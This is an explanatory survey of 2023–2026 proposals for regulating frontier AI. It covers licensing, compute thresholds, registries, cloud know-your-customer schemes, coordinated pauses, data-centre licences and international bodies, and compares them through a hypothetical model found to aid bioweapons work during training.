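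Most of the examples for the supervisory authority come from finance. Financial regulators in the United States and Europe publish the names of those who break insider trading rules, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of public companies. An authority for frontier AI would similarly need powers to demand documents, visit sites and order audits. Developers might also have to report serious accidents to it.

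An authority like this punishes a company after it has broken the rules. That is good enough for most products, because the company can recall them and pay for the damage. But a company that publishes the weights of a model that helps people design pathogens cannot recall them. The case for a licence rests mainly on this difference. Two American polls found 52 and 70 per cent support for a regulator that approves some AI systems in advance, though respondents did not have to decide what the regulator would test for.

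Anderljung and colleagues nonetheless say that licensing is only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They worry that rules written too early could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that badly aimed rules could slow research on making AI safe, and that an agency without enough experts would depend on the companies for its information. They therefore propose investing in standards and reporting now, and bringing in stricter enforcement when the risks justify it.

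The paper does not fully settle how much evidence of danger a government should have before it requires a licence. If dangerous capabilities can appear without anybody noticing, as the paper argues, a government that waits for evidence may introduce its licence one model too late. The paper partly addresses this by advising regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, but that assumption makes the argument for waiting rather weak.

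### A licence to release and a licence to develop

A government could require a licence at two points. A company would need a release licence before offering a new frontier model widely. It would have to show that the model met the safety standards, and would keep the licence only while it continued to comply. This is close to how governments treat medicines. A development licence would be needed earlier, before or during training.

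Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why a release licence might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or an employee can leak it. Companies also use new models internally and let paid testers try them, so a model can affect the world for months before its launch. A company could also keep a model private, use it to invent things and sell only the inventions, in which case a release licence would never apply to that model. A regulator that oversees development also learns about new techniques sooner and can update its rules.

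The conditions for a development licence would be mostly about the company. It would have to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before it began a new training run. This makes a development licence more intrusive, but in one respect easier to run. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but an inspector can check whether the company has locked the door. (Governments already require permission at this stage for experimental aircraft and for work with some dangerous pathogens.)

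The proposal leaves open whether the licence would cover the company or the particular activity, and which agency would issue it.

A company might respond to a licensing requirement by moving abroad. The paper suggests applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever it was trained, since companies will not want to give up a large market. This is a reasonable answer for a release licence but a weaker one for a development licence, because a company could train its model in a country without such rules and apply for permission only when it wanted to sell access at home.

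### How a developer would know whether the rules applied

If a rule covered only "models with dangerous capabilities", a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the rule required testing. A development licence would make this problem worse, because the developer would need to know whether the rule applied before training started.

Anderljung and colleagues consider a compute threshold. One simple option is to presume that any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more at 2023 prices, could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They chose a figure that was probably beyond every existing model, reasoning that models trained with more computation tend to have broader and deeper abilities, some of which are more likely to be dangerous. They did not find that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP.

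The compute threshold has the advantage of being simple and objective for a regulator. Developers plan their computation carefully for technical and financial reasons, so they know in advance whether a training run will exceed the threshold. It also selects companies that can presumably afford some safety tests, since they are already spending $100 million on computing.

The main flaw of a fixed compute threshold is that researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. The same amount of computation then produces a more capable model, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous each year. One proposal is to lower the threshold by a formula based on how well new models do on standard tests, much as some sums of money in American law rise with inflation, but it doesn't specify the formula. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every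 year, for example, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^26 / 2^t after t years, which is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years.

Lowering the threshold would keep the rule aimed at roughly the same abilities, but it would slowly remove one of the rule's advantages, because the rule would cover more developers, some with much less money. If the threshold stays where it is, the rule stays cheap but misses more of the models it was written for.

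Another weakness is that people can train a model further after its release. Somebody could download an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and train it with another 2 × 10^25, producing a model above the 10^26 threshold that no single developer built. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal requirements for publishing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, so from 10^25 or even 10^24 FLOP. This would extend regulation to many more developers than the handful they mainly had in mind.

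Another option was to replace the fixed number with a comparison to models that testers had already found to be safe. Any new model that looked likely to be less capable than one of these would be exempt, and the exemption would grow as regulators learned more. But it is hard to predict which of two models will be more capable. One may use more computation while the other has better data or a new algorithm, and a regulator would need sensitive company information to work out which of these mattered more.

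The paper makes no definite recommendation, but it is firmer in its support for using 10^26 operations as an exemption threshold, so that universities and small companies below it would know the rules did not apply to them. Some of its authors would have preferred to define frontier AI without mentioning danger, as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance by using more computation than any model already in use.

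### Could an agency have run it?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that a government could make licensing work. They are legal scholars and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, had given feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation*. They examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and ask whether the necessary technology and institutions exist for each.

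Licensing needs a standard that a product can pass or fail. Car regulators know what cars are for, so they can set a crash test that imitates a common kind of crash. A foundation model has no particular task, and its developer may not know what people will do with it. Guha and colleagues therefore think it is exceptionally hard to write approval standards for such a model in advance.

A dangerous-capability evaluation avoids part of this difficulty. The agency only has to find out whether a model can do a few particular things, such as helping somebody to make a pathogen, which is much narrower than predicting everything people will do with it. But the agency would still need agreed tests and a score at which it refuses the licence, and in 2023 it would have had neither. This part of the objection remains fairly strong, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still found a lack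 of consensus on outside testing in 2026.

Updates would also complicate licensing, because developers change their models often, and a change can fix one problem and introduce another. If every update needed a new licence, the agency would have more applications than it could handle, and useful repairs would be delayed. If no update needed one, a company could get approval for one model and sell another. Anderljung and colleagues propose a lighter assessment for large updates, but admit that somebody would still have to define "large". Guha and colleagues describe an experiment by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024. The FDA has begun to let makers describe some future changes in their first application, so that one approval covers them. Guha and colleagues doubt that this would transfer easily from a device with one job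 to a general-purpose model.

The number of applications might grow too. Guha and colleagues point out that anyone can read about the design of many advanced models and download the software and data to train one, and that small models keep catching up with large ones. They cite the company ThirdAI, which said in 2023 that it had matched a version of GPT-2 with 160 times less computation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Anderljung and colleagues wanted to license the newest models.

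If one year's frontier model is dangerous, a cheap model may be dangerous in the same way a few years later, and a licensing agency cannot watch everybody who builds one. Anderljung and colleagues accept this. Their scheme relies on frontier models remaining expensive, and they say that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate how people use models and to defend against dangerous uses.

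Guha and colleagues also expect developers to evade licensing, especially those outside the United States. They compare it with American export controls on advanced technology, which companies have avoided by altering their products to fall just outside the rules. They also doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical staff. Anderljung and colleagues share this concern and want governments to make AI expertise a priority, but it would be hard to outbid AI companies for experts.

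Another objection was that a licence might target the wrong thing. In mid-2023, researchers at MIT reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots for an hour and obtained a list of possible pandemic pathogens and advice on how to get them. Guha and colleagues found broadly similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argue that if the information is already public, a government that wants to prevent bioweapons might do more good by controlling laboratories and materials.

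Anderljung and colleagues agree with their critics that companies that make DNA should screen their orders, and a chatbot that was no better than Wikipedia would pass the proposed test for uplift. The two sides disagree about what to expect from later models, and a comparison with the chatbots of 2023 cannot settle that.

Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators first run "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under supervision before a wide release. Regulators and companies would learn what the tests can detect before any company's business depended on the results. *Frontier AI Regulation* similarly puts standards before licences.

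### Who would have gained from a licence?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also argued that licensing would not work and that it would concentrate the market in a few companies. These objections can both be true, because a licence could easily fail to stop a determined criminal or a foreign laboratory while still costing an honest start-up a great deal of money.

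Guha and colleagues make the same point about concentration with evidence from other industries. They cite a study that found a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new medicine to market in the United States, and the drug industry is known for its high barriers to entry. Large AI companies could afford lawyers and test teams more easily than their challengers, and a licence with heavy enough requirements would amount to a partial ban.

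That drug figure includes years of research, so it is not an estimate of what a licence costs. The compute threshold also exempts most small companies. A start-up that builds an application on another developer's model would not need a licence, and Anderljung and colleagues argue that it might even benefit, since the model's developer would already have dealt with some of the risks. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers that do exceed the threshold, and powers for governments to act against companies that abuse a dominant position.

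These measures would help the big developers' customers more than the developers' rivals. A new company that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually cross the threshold and satisfy an agency whose staff learned their jobs by dealing with established companies. Anderljung and colleagues themselves list the centralisation of power among the possible harms of their proposal.

Many people suspected that the companies wanted this result, partly because the head of OpenAI had asked the Senate for licences in May and OpenAI published the paper in July. Guha and colleagues repeatedly attribute the paper's licensing proposals to "OpenAI researchers", although only four of its 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation. In a sense this mistake supports the suspicion, because it shows how closely readers associated licensing with the company.

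The companies' interests are not evidence that the proposal is wrong, since an airline may also want its competitors to meet good safety rules. The more practical worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Guha and colleagues think licensing is especially prone to capture, and they cite research that found states were more likely to license health-care occupations where physicians' groups lobbied more. Licensing a few very large companies is different from licensing thousands of nurses or opticians, but it is not obviously less prone to capture, because an AI agency would have to get much of its knowledge from those companies.

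Anderljung and colleagues propose some familiar defences against industry capture of the regulator. Former regulators would have to wait before taking jobs in the industry, and staff would rotate between roles. The agency would draw on independent experts, reassess its rules regularly and involve many interest groups in writing them. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that a corrupt or authoritarian government might use its control over AI for its own purposes, and they say this danger needs a much more thorough treatment than they give it.

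### The case for open release

A licence for frontier models would be hardest on developers who publish their weights, because they cannot promise to monitor a model or withdraw it later. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who had given feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation*, defended open release in the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published within days of the paper. His wider concern was about power, because if only a few companies and governments could use the most capable models without restrictions, everyone else would have to trust them.

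Guha and colleagues cite Howard's essay when they argue that licensing could make it harder for users to expose harms. They note that open access has helped people find and fix security problems in software, and that much of what the public knows about large models comes from researchers who could study open ones.

Anderljung and colleagues agree with much of this. They call open-sourcing a potentially important public good that lowers costs and helps outsiders hold developers accountable. But they compare a dangerous model to a newly discovered security flaw, which researchers keep quiet about until the affected company has had time to fix it. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a software company can usually fix a flaw in weeks or months. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, the fix might be a new vaccine or a worldwide system for screening DNA orders, and the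 model could stay closed for years.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues examined open release at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (September 2023). They accept that it has done more good than harm for most software and most AI so far, but argue that the risks of some highly capable models they expected soon could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They recommend that developers assess a model's risks before releasing it and, if the risks are that high, withhold the weights, at least at first.

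They then ask what people want from openness and whether there are other ways to get it. For example, outside researchers can examine a model through controlled access, and a developer can release it in stages. This answers the argument about finding mistakes well, provided the developer lets critical researchers in. It answers Howard less completely, because a company that grants access can also take it away, and so keeps the power he was worried about.

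The disagreement therefore depends a lot on which danger seems worse. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist with a capable model will accept a few powerful companies if that keeps the weights secure, while someone who mainly fears the companies will want the weights published and will put more effort into defences. The tests in the two central papers can help assess the first danger, but they were not designed to measure the second.

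### Too weak for some safety advocates

Some people who worried about catastrophic risks objected instead that the proposed penalties were much too mild for a technology that might kill everyone.

The critics had a point about the examples. Anderljung and colleagues suggest barring a company from the market for "particularly egregious" breaches, such as repeatedly releasing models that significantly help cybercriminals, causing billions of dollars of damage, and ignoring explicit instructions from a regulator. By then the regulator has already failed several times. The critics wanted government inspectors to oversee training runs, check that developers were following the rules, and stop a run if they were not. A development licence could include all of this, but the paper mainly presents oversight of development as a way for regulators to learn, and says little about using it to halt a dangerous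 run.

One of the co-authors replied, in a personal capacity, that no system can guarantee perfect compliance and that the models of the time did not require it. The aim had been to find steps that people from companies, universities and non-profits could all support, and to set up an ordinary regulatory process before models became much more dangerous.

This is a fair defence of the paper as a first step, and it also explains why the paper defines the licence so loosely. A proposal that named the agency, the tests and the power to stop a training run would have been easier to judge, but some of the paper's authors would probably not have signed it.

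### Limits in American law

Even a well-designed licence would have to withstand legal challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American law would treat a requirement that companies get government approval before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it. Mark and Scher work for two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and favour this kind of regulation, so they look for a version that judges would accept.

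The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts have sometimes treated software as speech. In the 1990s a researcher challenged a rule that required a licence to export an encryption program he had written, and a federal court accepted that his code was a form of expression. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other, but probably not the weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human can read. Text that somebody produces with a model would probably count as that person's speech. The Supreme Court has not decided any of these questions.

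If a court found that a licence restricted speech, the government could still defend it. The law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal to a judge, and the government would have to justify any refusal. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with approval regulation, in which the company must prove that its product is safe. An agency that refused a licence only because it was unsure whether a model was safe might lose in court. These conditions would not apply if the court decided that the licence was neutral about content and regulated only the time, place and manner of speech.

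How closely a court examines a rule also depends on what the rule targets. A test of whether a model gives out instructions for bioweapons depends on the content of its answers, so a court might apply "strict scrutiny". The government would then have to show a compelling reason for the rule and that it restricted no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this standard. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was coming. They are less confident about rules aimed at the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, which some judges may find too abstract. A rule that did not depend on content would face a less demanding standard, and courts have upheld restrictions on software for making guns.

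The more serious obstacles are in administrative law. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of the law. No existing agency has clear authority over what AI models can do, so Congress would have to pass a new law. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence and that it is a poor basis for stopping a company from releasing software.

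The new agency would then have to write rules, which American agencies do slowly. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major draft. The public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the agency has to respond to the comments. The White House can then take another 90 days to review the final version. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies, it also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, so their total seems to leave out the final review. An agency might have to repeat much of this whenever it changed its tests.

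The agency also cannot save time by guessing at the score at which it would refuse a licence, because a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has not given good reasons for it. The agency would need evidence for the score, and that evidence might be out of date by the time the rule took effect. Anderljung and colleagues had the same worry about hardened rules.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from many of these procedures. This has precedent, as a government survey in 2012 found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But public comment lets universities, small companies and civil society groups find out what a regulator is planning and object to it. Anderljung and colleagues were counting on those groups to stop the largest developers from writing the rules. An agency that skipped public comment could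 keep up with the technology more easily, but it would hear mostly from the companies it was supposed to license.

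## Who else could have stopped a model under the other 2023 proposals?

A national licence would have given one agency the power to stop a model. Other proposals from 2023 would have given all or part of that power to rival developers, the companies that rent out computers, foreign governments or an international body.

To compare the proposals, suppose a developer is halfway through a large training run when its staff test a copy of the unfinished model and find that it gives serious help with making a biological weapon. Under the workflow in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the developer should pause and investigate. But only its employees know about the result, the run has already cost a great deal, and a pause would help its competitors. If the developer carries on, stopping it would require someone outside the company to learn of the result and have the power to halt the run.

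### What a government could have started with

In October 2023, Helen Toner and Timothy Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier* sorted possible rules by how soon a government could use them. Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and sat on OpenAI's board. Fist worked at the Center for a New American Security. That summer their organisations had held workshops with supporters and sceptics of frontier regulation, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI had contributed technical advice.

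Toner and Fist thought a registry of frontier models was nearly ready. Developers would have to register a model before anyone could legally use, buy or sell it. They would tell a regulator how much computation the model needed, what data and design they used, how it performed in tests (including tests for dangerous capabilities) and how they managed risks. The office running the registry could later grow into a stronger regulator.

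Licences for training and compulsory evaluations were further from ready. Agreed tests and expert staff were lacking, and heavy requirements risked pushing developers to build systems outside the rules. Toner and Fist suggested that developers first report the tests they were already running, and that regulators turn these into requirements over time. Rules to protect models from theft were closer to ready, since existing software security standards would mostly fit.

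They also preferred to define a frontier model as one at or beyond the current cutting edge, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had defined it by how dangerous it might be. The cutting-edge definition suits a registry meant to keep the government informed about new models, but it suits a safety rule less well, because a model that can help make a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear.

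In the biological case, a registry would probably alert the government to the result, but would not give it the power to halt the run. The alert might also come late, because Toner and Fist describe reports on planned or completed systems. A developer could register its plan, find the problem months later and not have to report it until training finished. To prevent this delay, a registry would have to require developers to report serious findings immediately.

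They saw light rules for computing providers as a useful complement. By their standard, a scheme that needed only a customer's name and bill was much closer to ready than one that needed an agreed test for bioweapons. A scheme that needed many countries to agree on that test was presumably even further from ready.

### The company that rents out the computers

Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make those companies check who is renting. The idea comes from banking rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity.

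The proposal was partly a response to a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed banning this access completely, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip.

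The scheme starts with a compute threshold, initially set at about what developers had used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total compute without looking at its data. For example, 10,000 chips that each carry out 3 × 10^14 operations a second would do about 2.6 × 10^23 a day and reach a threshold of 10^25 after 39 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which here would come on days 20 and 31.

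Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider has to verify that the company exists, find out who runs and ultimately owns it, and ask in general terms what the computing is for. The provider cuts off any customer that reaches the threshold without passing these checks. After the checks, it keeps records, watches for changes in use and reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Such a customer might have unclear funding or close ties to a country of concern, or might request far more computing than today's leading models needed.

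A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme. It could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules, and penalise providers that deliberately failed to comply. Egan and Heim wanted the penalties to be large enough to make providers comply, because American banks had mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

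The cloud company would not learn from any of this whether its customer's model can help make a weapon. It sees how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but not the code, the data or the test results, and it may not even be able to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. A well-known American developer with ordinary shareholders would probably pass every check even if its model had alarming test results, so the scheme is much better at catching a front company for a foreign military.

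If the government knew about the result and had the legal power to stop the run, it could still order the cloud company to switch off the computing. Egan and Heim suggest a milder version, in which providers check that customers follow compulsory safety practices before giving them access. But cutting off the computing only stops further training, and the developer may already have a copy of the dangerous model, which it could run on far fewer chips.

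A threshold high enough to spare most businesses also misses small models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons without using much computation, and they would leave those models to other safeguards. They also leave open whether to cover companies that train on their own chips, which the government would probably need new legal authority to do. This is a large gap because a company such as Google both sells computing and uses it.

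A customer could also split its work between several providers and stay below the threshold at each one. Providers could catch this by comparing their customers, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim thought this problem was solvable, because American authorities had already said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Toner and Fist worried that if the rules became too burdensome, developers might learn to train on scattered or less advanced chips, which would be much harder to monitor.

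### A pause among competitors

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model failed an evaluation, other developers should pause too. The scheme could range from voluntary to legally required, and could be run by the developers jointly, an auditor or a regulator.

Under this arrangement, the developer's rivals learn of the biological result, which no cloud company would. The developer also loses much less by reporting the result honestly, because its competitors stop too instead of catching up while it pauses alone. The leader still has the most to lose from a pause, though, and a company that has fallen behind may welcome one.

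The developers would have to agree, before a bad result, on what counts as failing, which work must stop, and what evidence would let everyone start again. They would also need a way to warn each other without spreading dangerous knowledge, because a detailed account of how a model became good at designing pathogens would help anyone who wanted to build another such model.

Competition law is an obstacle to AI developers jointly stopping work. Companies that agree not to develop a product are restricting supply, and competition authorities exist partly to prevent such agreements. If cloud companies have to be careful about comparing customers, AI developers have much more reason to worry about agreeing to stop. A court might allow such an agreement if there were a real danger to public safety, but few companies would want to be the test case.

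A pause required by law would presumably remove most of this problem, because the developers would be obeying the government instead of a private agreement. But it would need a legislature to pass the law and a regulator to enforce it, and an attraction of a voluntary pause is that it can start without either. A voluntary pause can do little about a developer that ignores it, beyond creating bad publicity, and nothing about a developer that never joined.

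### A licence for the data centre

Microsoft wanted the government to license data centres as well as models. *Governing AI* (2023), published on 25 May with a foreword by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, divides the technology into layers and proposes different rules for each. Applications would mostly fall under existing law. For example, a bank that may not discriminate when it grants mortgages may not use AI to do so either. The most capable models and the data centres behind them would need new law and a new agency.

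Under the proposed model licence, a developer would notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected new capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it before release. The run would pass through several checkpoints. The agency would first use a compute threshold to decide which models needed a licence, then switch to a capability threshold as soon as researchers could define capabilities well enough.

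Developers could train and run highly capable models only in licensed data centres. The data centre's operator would need a separate licence, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems. The operator would help check that its customers had the right licences, and might report any computing use large enough to be a major training run.

This last duty addresses a gap in ordinary licensing. If a developer trained a model without telling the agency, the agency could still learn of the run from the data centre's report. It could also compare developers' reports with those from data centres.

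In the biological case, the agency would already know about the run and, if the developer was honest, would probably learn of the result at the next checkpoint. It could then act against the developer, the data centre or both. But Microsoft does not specify who decides at a checkpoint, whether a bad result must stop the run, or what the penalty is for training without a licence. Smith's spoken version was weaker still. According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*, he wanted a licence so that "before such a model is deployed, the agency is informed of the testing". An agency told about the tests only before release would not hear of a bad result while the model was still training.

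The blueprint also proposes "safety brakes" for AI systems that control power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure. Operators would have to be able to shut such a system down, and the data centre would provide a second way to do so. This is sensible for a power grid but not much help against a bioweapon, because someone could still use the instructions a model gave them before it was switched off.

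A rule that restricted advanced AI to licensed data centres could have brought Microsoft more customers, because it sold computing to other companies and owned the Iowa data centre where OpenAI had developed GPT-4. Microsoft responded that other companies, including AI developers, could build data centres and apply for licences. But fewer of them could afford to do so. Smith kept the safety brakes and the duty to know one's customer and one's cloud in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Microsoft's later response to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

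### Requirements that wait for a dangerous capability

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wanted governments to be able to do more. Their paper appeared in October 2023, and *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024. Most of its 25 authors were university researchers, including several in China.

The revised paper proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. If progress is fast, developers face strict requirements early, and if it is slow, the requirements relax. This is a clever way to legislate before anyone knows how dangerous the next model will be, because politicians who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if AI reaches a particular capability. The proposal leaves open who decides when that has happened.

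Governments would monitor the development of frontier models and the use of supercomputers. External auditors would work on site from the start of a model's development, with access to its internal workings and permission to fine-tune it. The developer would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards and gives evidence that the system will stay within limits set by the government. The government would have experts check the argument, and the developer would be liable if its safety claims later proved false.

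For exceptionally capable models, Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license development, halt it in response to worrying capabilities, and require security good enough to keep out state-backed hackers. Until such laws exist, they want companies to publish "if-then" commitments stating which safety measures they will take if they find particular capabilities in their models.

This scheme handles the biological case best. The auditors might see the result as soon as the developer did, or find it first, and the government could stop both the training and any release. Whistleblower protections would make the result harder to hide. The safety case might prevent the situation, since the developer would have to explain before the run why it was unlikely to produce such a model.

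The scheme depends on the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, so they want large safety margins. If the staff in the example had asked slightly different questions, they and the auditors might have found nothing. The regulators would also need far more money and talent than almost any policy plan of the time offered. In 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors still had much less access than the scheme requires.

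A more basic doubt is whether governments can regulate development at all. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, argues that governments can feasibly regulate how people use AI in their own countries, and have begun to, but that structural constraints weaken the usual methods for regulating the development of more capable systems at the global frontier. In the biological case, regulating only use could fail because thieves could copy the model before it has any legal users. National regulation of development could also fail, because a regulator can halt the run in its own country but not a similar one abroad.

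### A certificate for the whole country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization to deal with AI developed abroad. It would certify countries rather than companies. To get a certificate, a country would need laws that met an international minimum standard and a regulator able to enforce them.

The certificate would matter because certified countries would refuse to import goods made with any AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. The precedents include aviation, where some countries bar airlines based in states that fall short of international safety standards.

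In a stricter version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. International punishments often fail because each country hopes another will take on the burden of imposing them. If the restrictions are already law, they apply unless a government acts to stop enforcing them. However, a strict agreement is harder to start, and Trager and colleagues concede that if one key country left, others might follow.

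They sketch a possible standard with three kinds of national licence. One would cover models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. Another would cover companies that use large amounts of computing. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and these data centres could not serve unlicensed companies or projects. Developers would have to give their regulator details of a model before creating it, and the developers or a third party would evaluate its risks.

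If the developer in the example works in a certified country, its national regulator should therefore hear about the result and be able to stop the run. The international organisation would probably not hear about it. Trager and colleagues deliberately left the inspection of advanced developers to those developers' own governments, because they feared that international inspectors could take away the secrets of how to build a dangerous model. Smaller countries could still ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them.

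But a government may not want to stop its leading AI company. The organisation could withdraw the country's certificate once it realised the regulator was failing, but the model would have finished training by then. Losing the certificate would also hurt every other company in that country that uses AI in its exports. This penalty would be easiest to impose on a small country and hardest to impose on the United States or China, where an ignored warning would matter most.

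The proposal excludes military and intelligence AI. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules are more achievable and that waiting for arms control would delay them. They are probably right, but a developer that could not continue a training run as a civilian project might be able to interest its defence ministry in it.

They wanted countries to agree on the structure within six months of a planned global summit on AI safety. In 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommended a conditional AI safety treaty and cited their paper.

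### Four international bodies

A month before the certification proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed more broadly what international bodies could do. It describes four possible institutions, which could be new or grow out of existing ones. Three people, including Robert Trager and Lewis Ho, worked on both papers.

A Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. It might eventually establish how dangerous a model like the one in the example was. But 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for a recent climate assessment, and there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. A commission could help governments agree on a future rule, but it would be far too slow to affect a training run in progress.

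An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues describe monitoring ranging from self-reporting by countries to inspections of large data centres. Inspectors might notice an undeclared training run, but they would need access to the model or its test results to learn about the weapon. Countries would be less willing to accept more intrusive inspections. The standards might also arrive late, because international bodies write them slowly and a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later.

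A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced models and give poorer countries access to them. It could offer that access as a reward for accepting safety rules, and its models could let experts start studying new threats earlier. But if one of its own models proved dangerous, fulfilling its purpose of sharing access widely would also spread the model's help with weapons. Ho and colleagues recognise this and want strict limits on how the model's weights are transferred.

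The fourth body, an AI Safety Project, would bring together researchers, computing power and access to leading models. If the developer gave them access, the researchers might work out why the model had learned so much about pathogens and how to remove that knowledge. Ho and colleagues doubt that developers would give enough access. They also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the leading companies, whose staff found the problem in this example.

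The Governance Organization comes closest to having power over a developer, but it would still mostly have to act through governments.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who learns of the biological result | Who can halt the run | What happens to a developer that ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry (Toner and Fist) | The model meets a definition of "frontier" | The regulator, perhaps only after training | The developer | It cannot legally sell the model |
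| Customer checks (Egan and Heim) | The customer nears a compute threshold | Nobody outside the developer | The cloud company, on government orders, if the customer has broken the rules | It loses access to rented computing |
| Coordinated pause (Alaga and Schuett) | A model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation | Other developers, and an auditor or regulator in some versions | The developer; a regulator if the law requires a pause | Bad publicity in the voluntary version; legal penalties if the law sets them |
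| Model and data-centre licences (Microsoft) | A compute threshold, later a capability threshold | The agency, probably at a checkpoint | Probably the agency, through either licence | Unspecified; presumably it loses its licence |
| Automatic requirements (Bengio and colleagues) | AI reaches a capability milestone | Auditors and the government | The government | The government can halt its work; it is liable for false safety claims |
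| Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | National licensing thresholds; for a country, failure to meet the standard | The national regulator | The national regulator | National penalties; its country may lose trade if the regulator does not act |
| Four institutions (Ho and colleagues) | Varies; a Governance Organization would apply international standards | Possibly inspectors or safety researchers, if they get access | National governments | Whatever national law provides |

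## Which regulated industries did the papers take as their model?

Most of these schemes have a precedent in an older industry, though they usually took one feature at a time rather than copying a whole system. Anderljung and colleagues name air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries in which a company needs government permission before doing something dangerous, and must then report regularly and follow safety rules.

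| Feature borrowed | Source industry | Counterpart in AI | Who borrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell, after testing | Medicines | Licence to release a model | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Permission to try out an unfinished product, under restrictions | Experimental aircraft | Licence to develop a model | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Registration, security checks and inspections for people who hold dangerous material | Research on dangerous pathogens and toxins | Security conditions during development | Anderljung and colleagues |
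| A licence that the authorities can take away | Banking | Loss of the licence after a breach | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Safety testing of products | Food, drugs, airliners and cars | Dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations | Shevlane and colleagues |
| International standards and oversight | Nuclear energy, aviation and finance | An international AI organisation | Trager and colleagues; Ho and colleagues |

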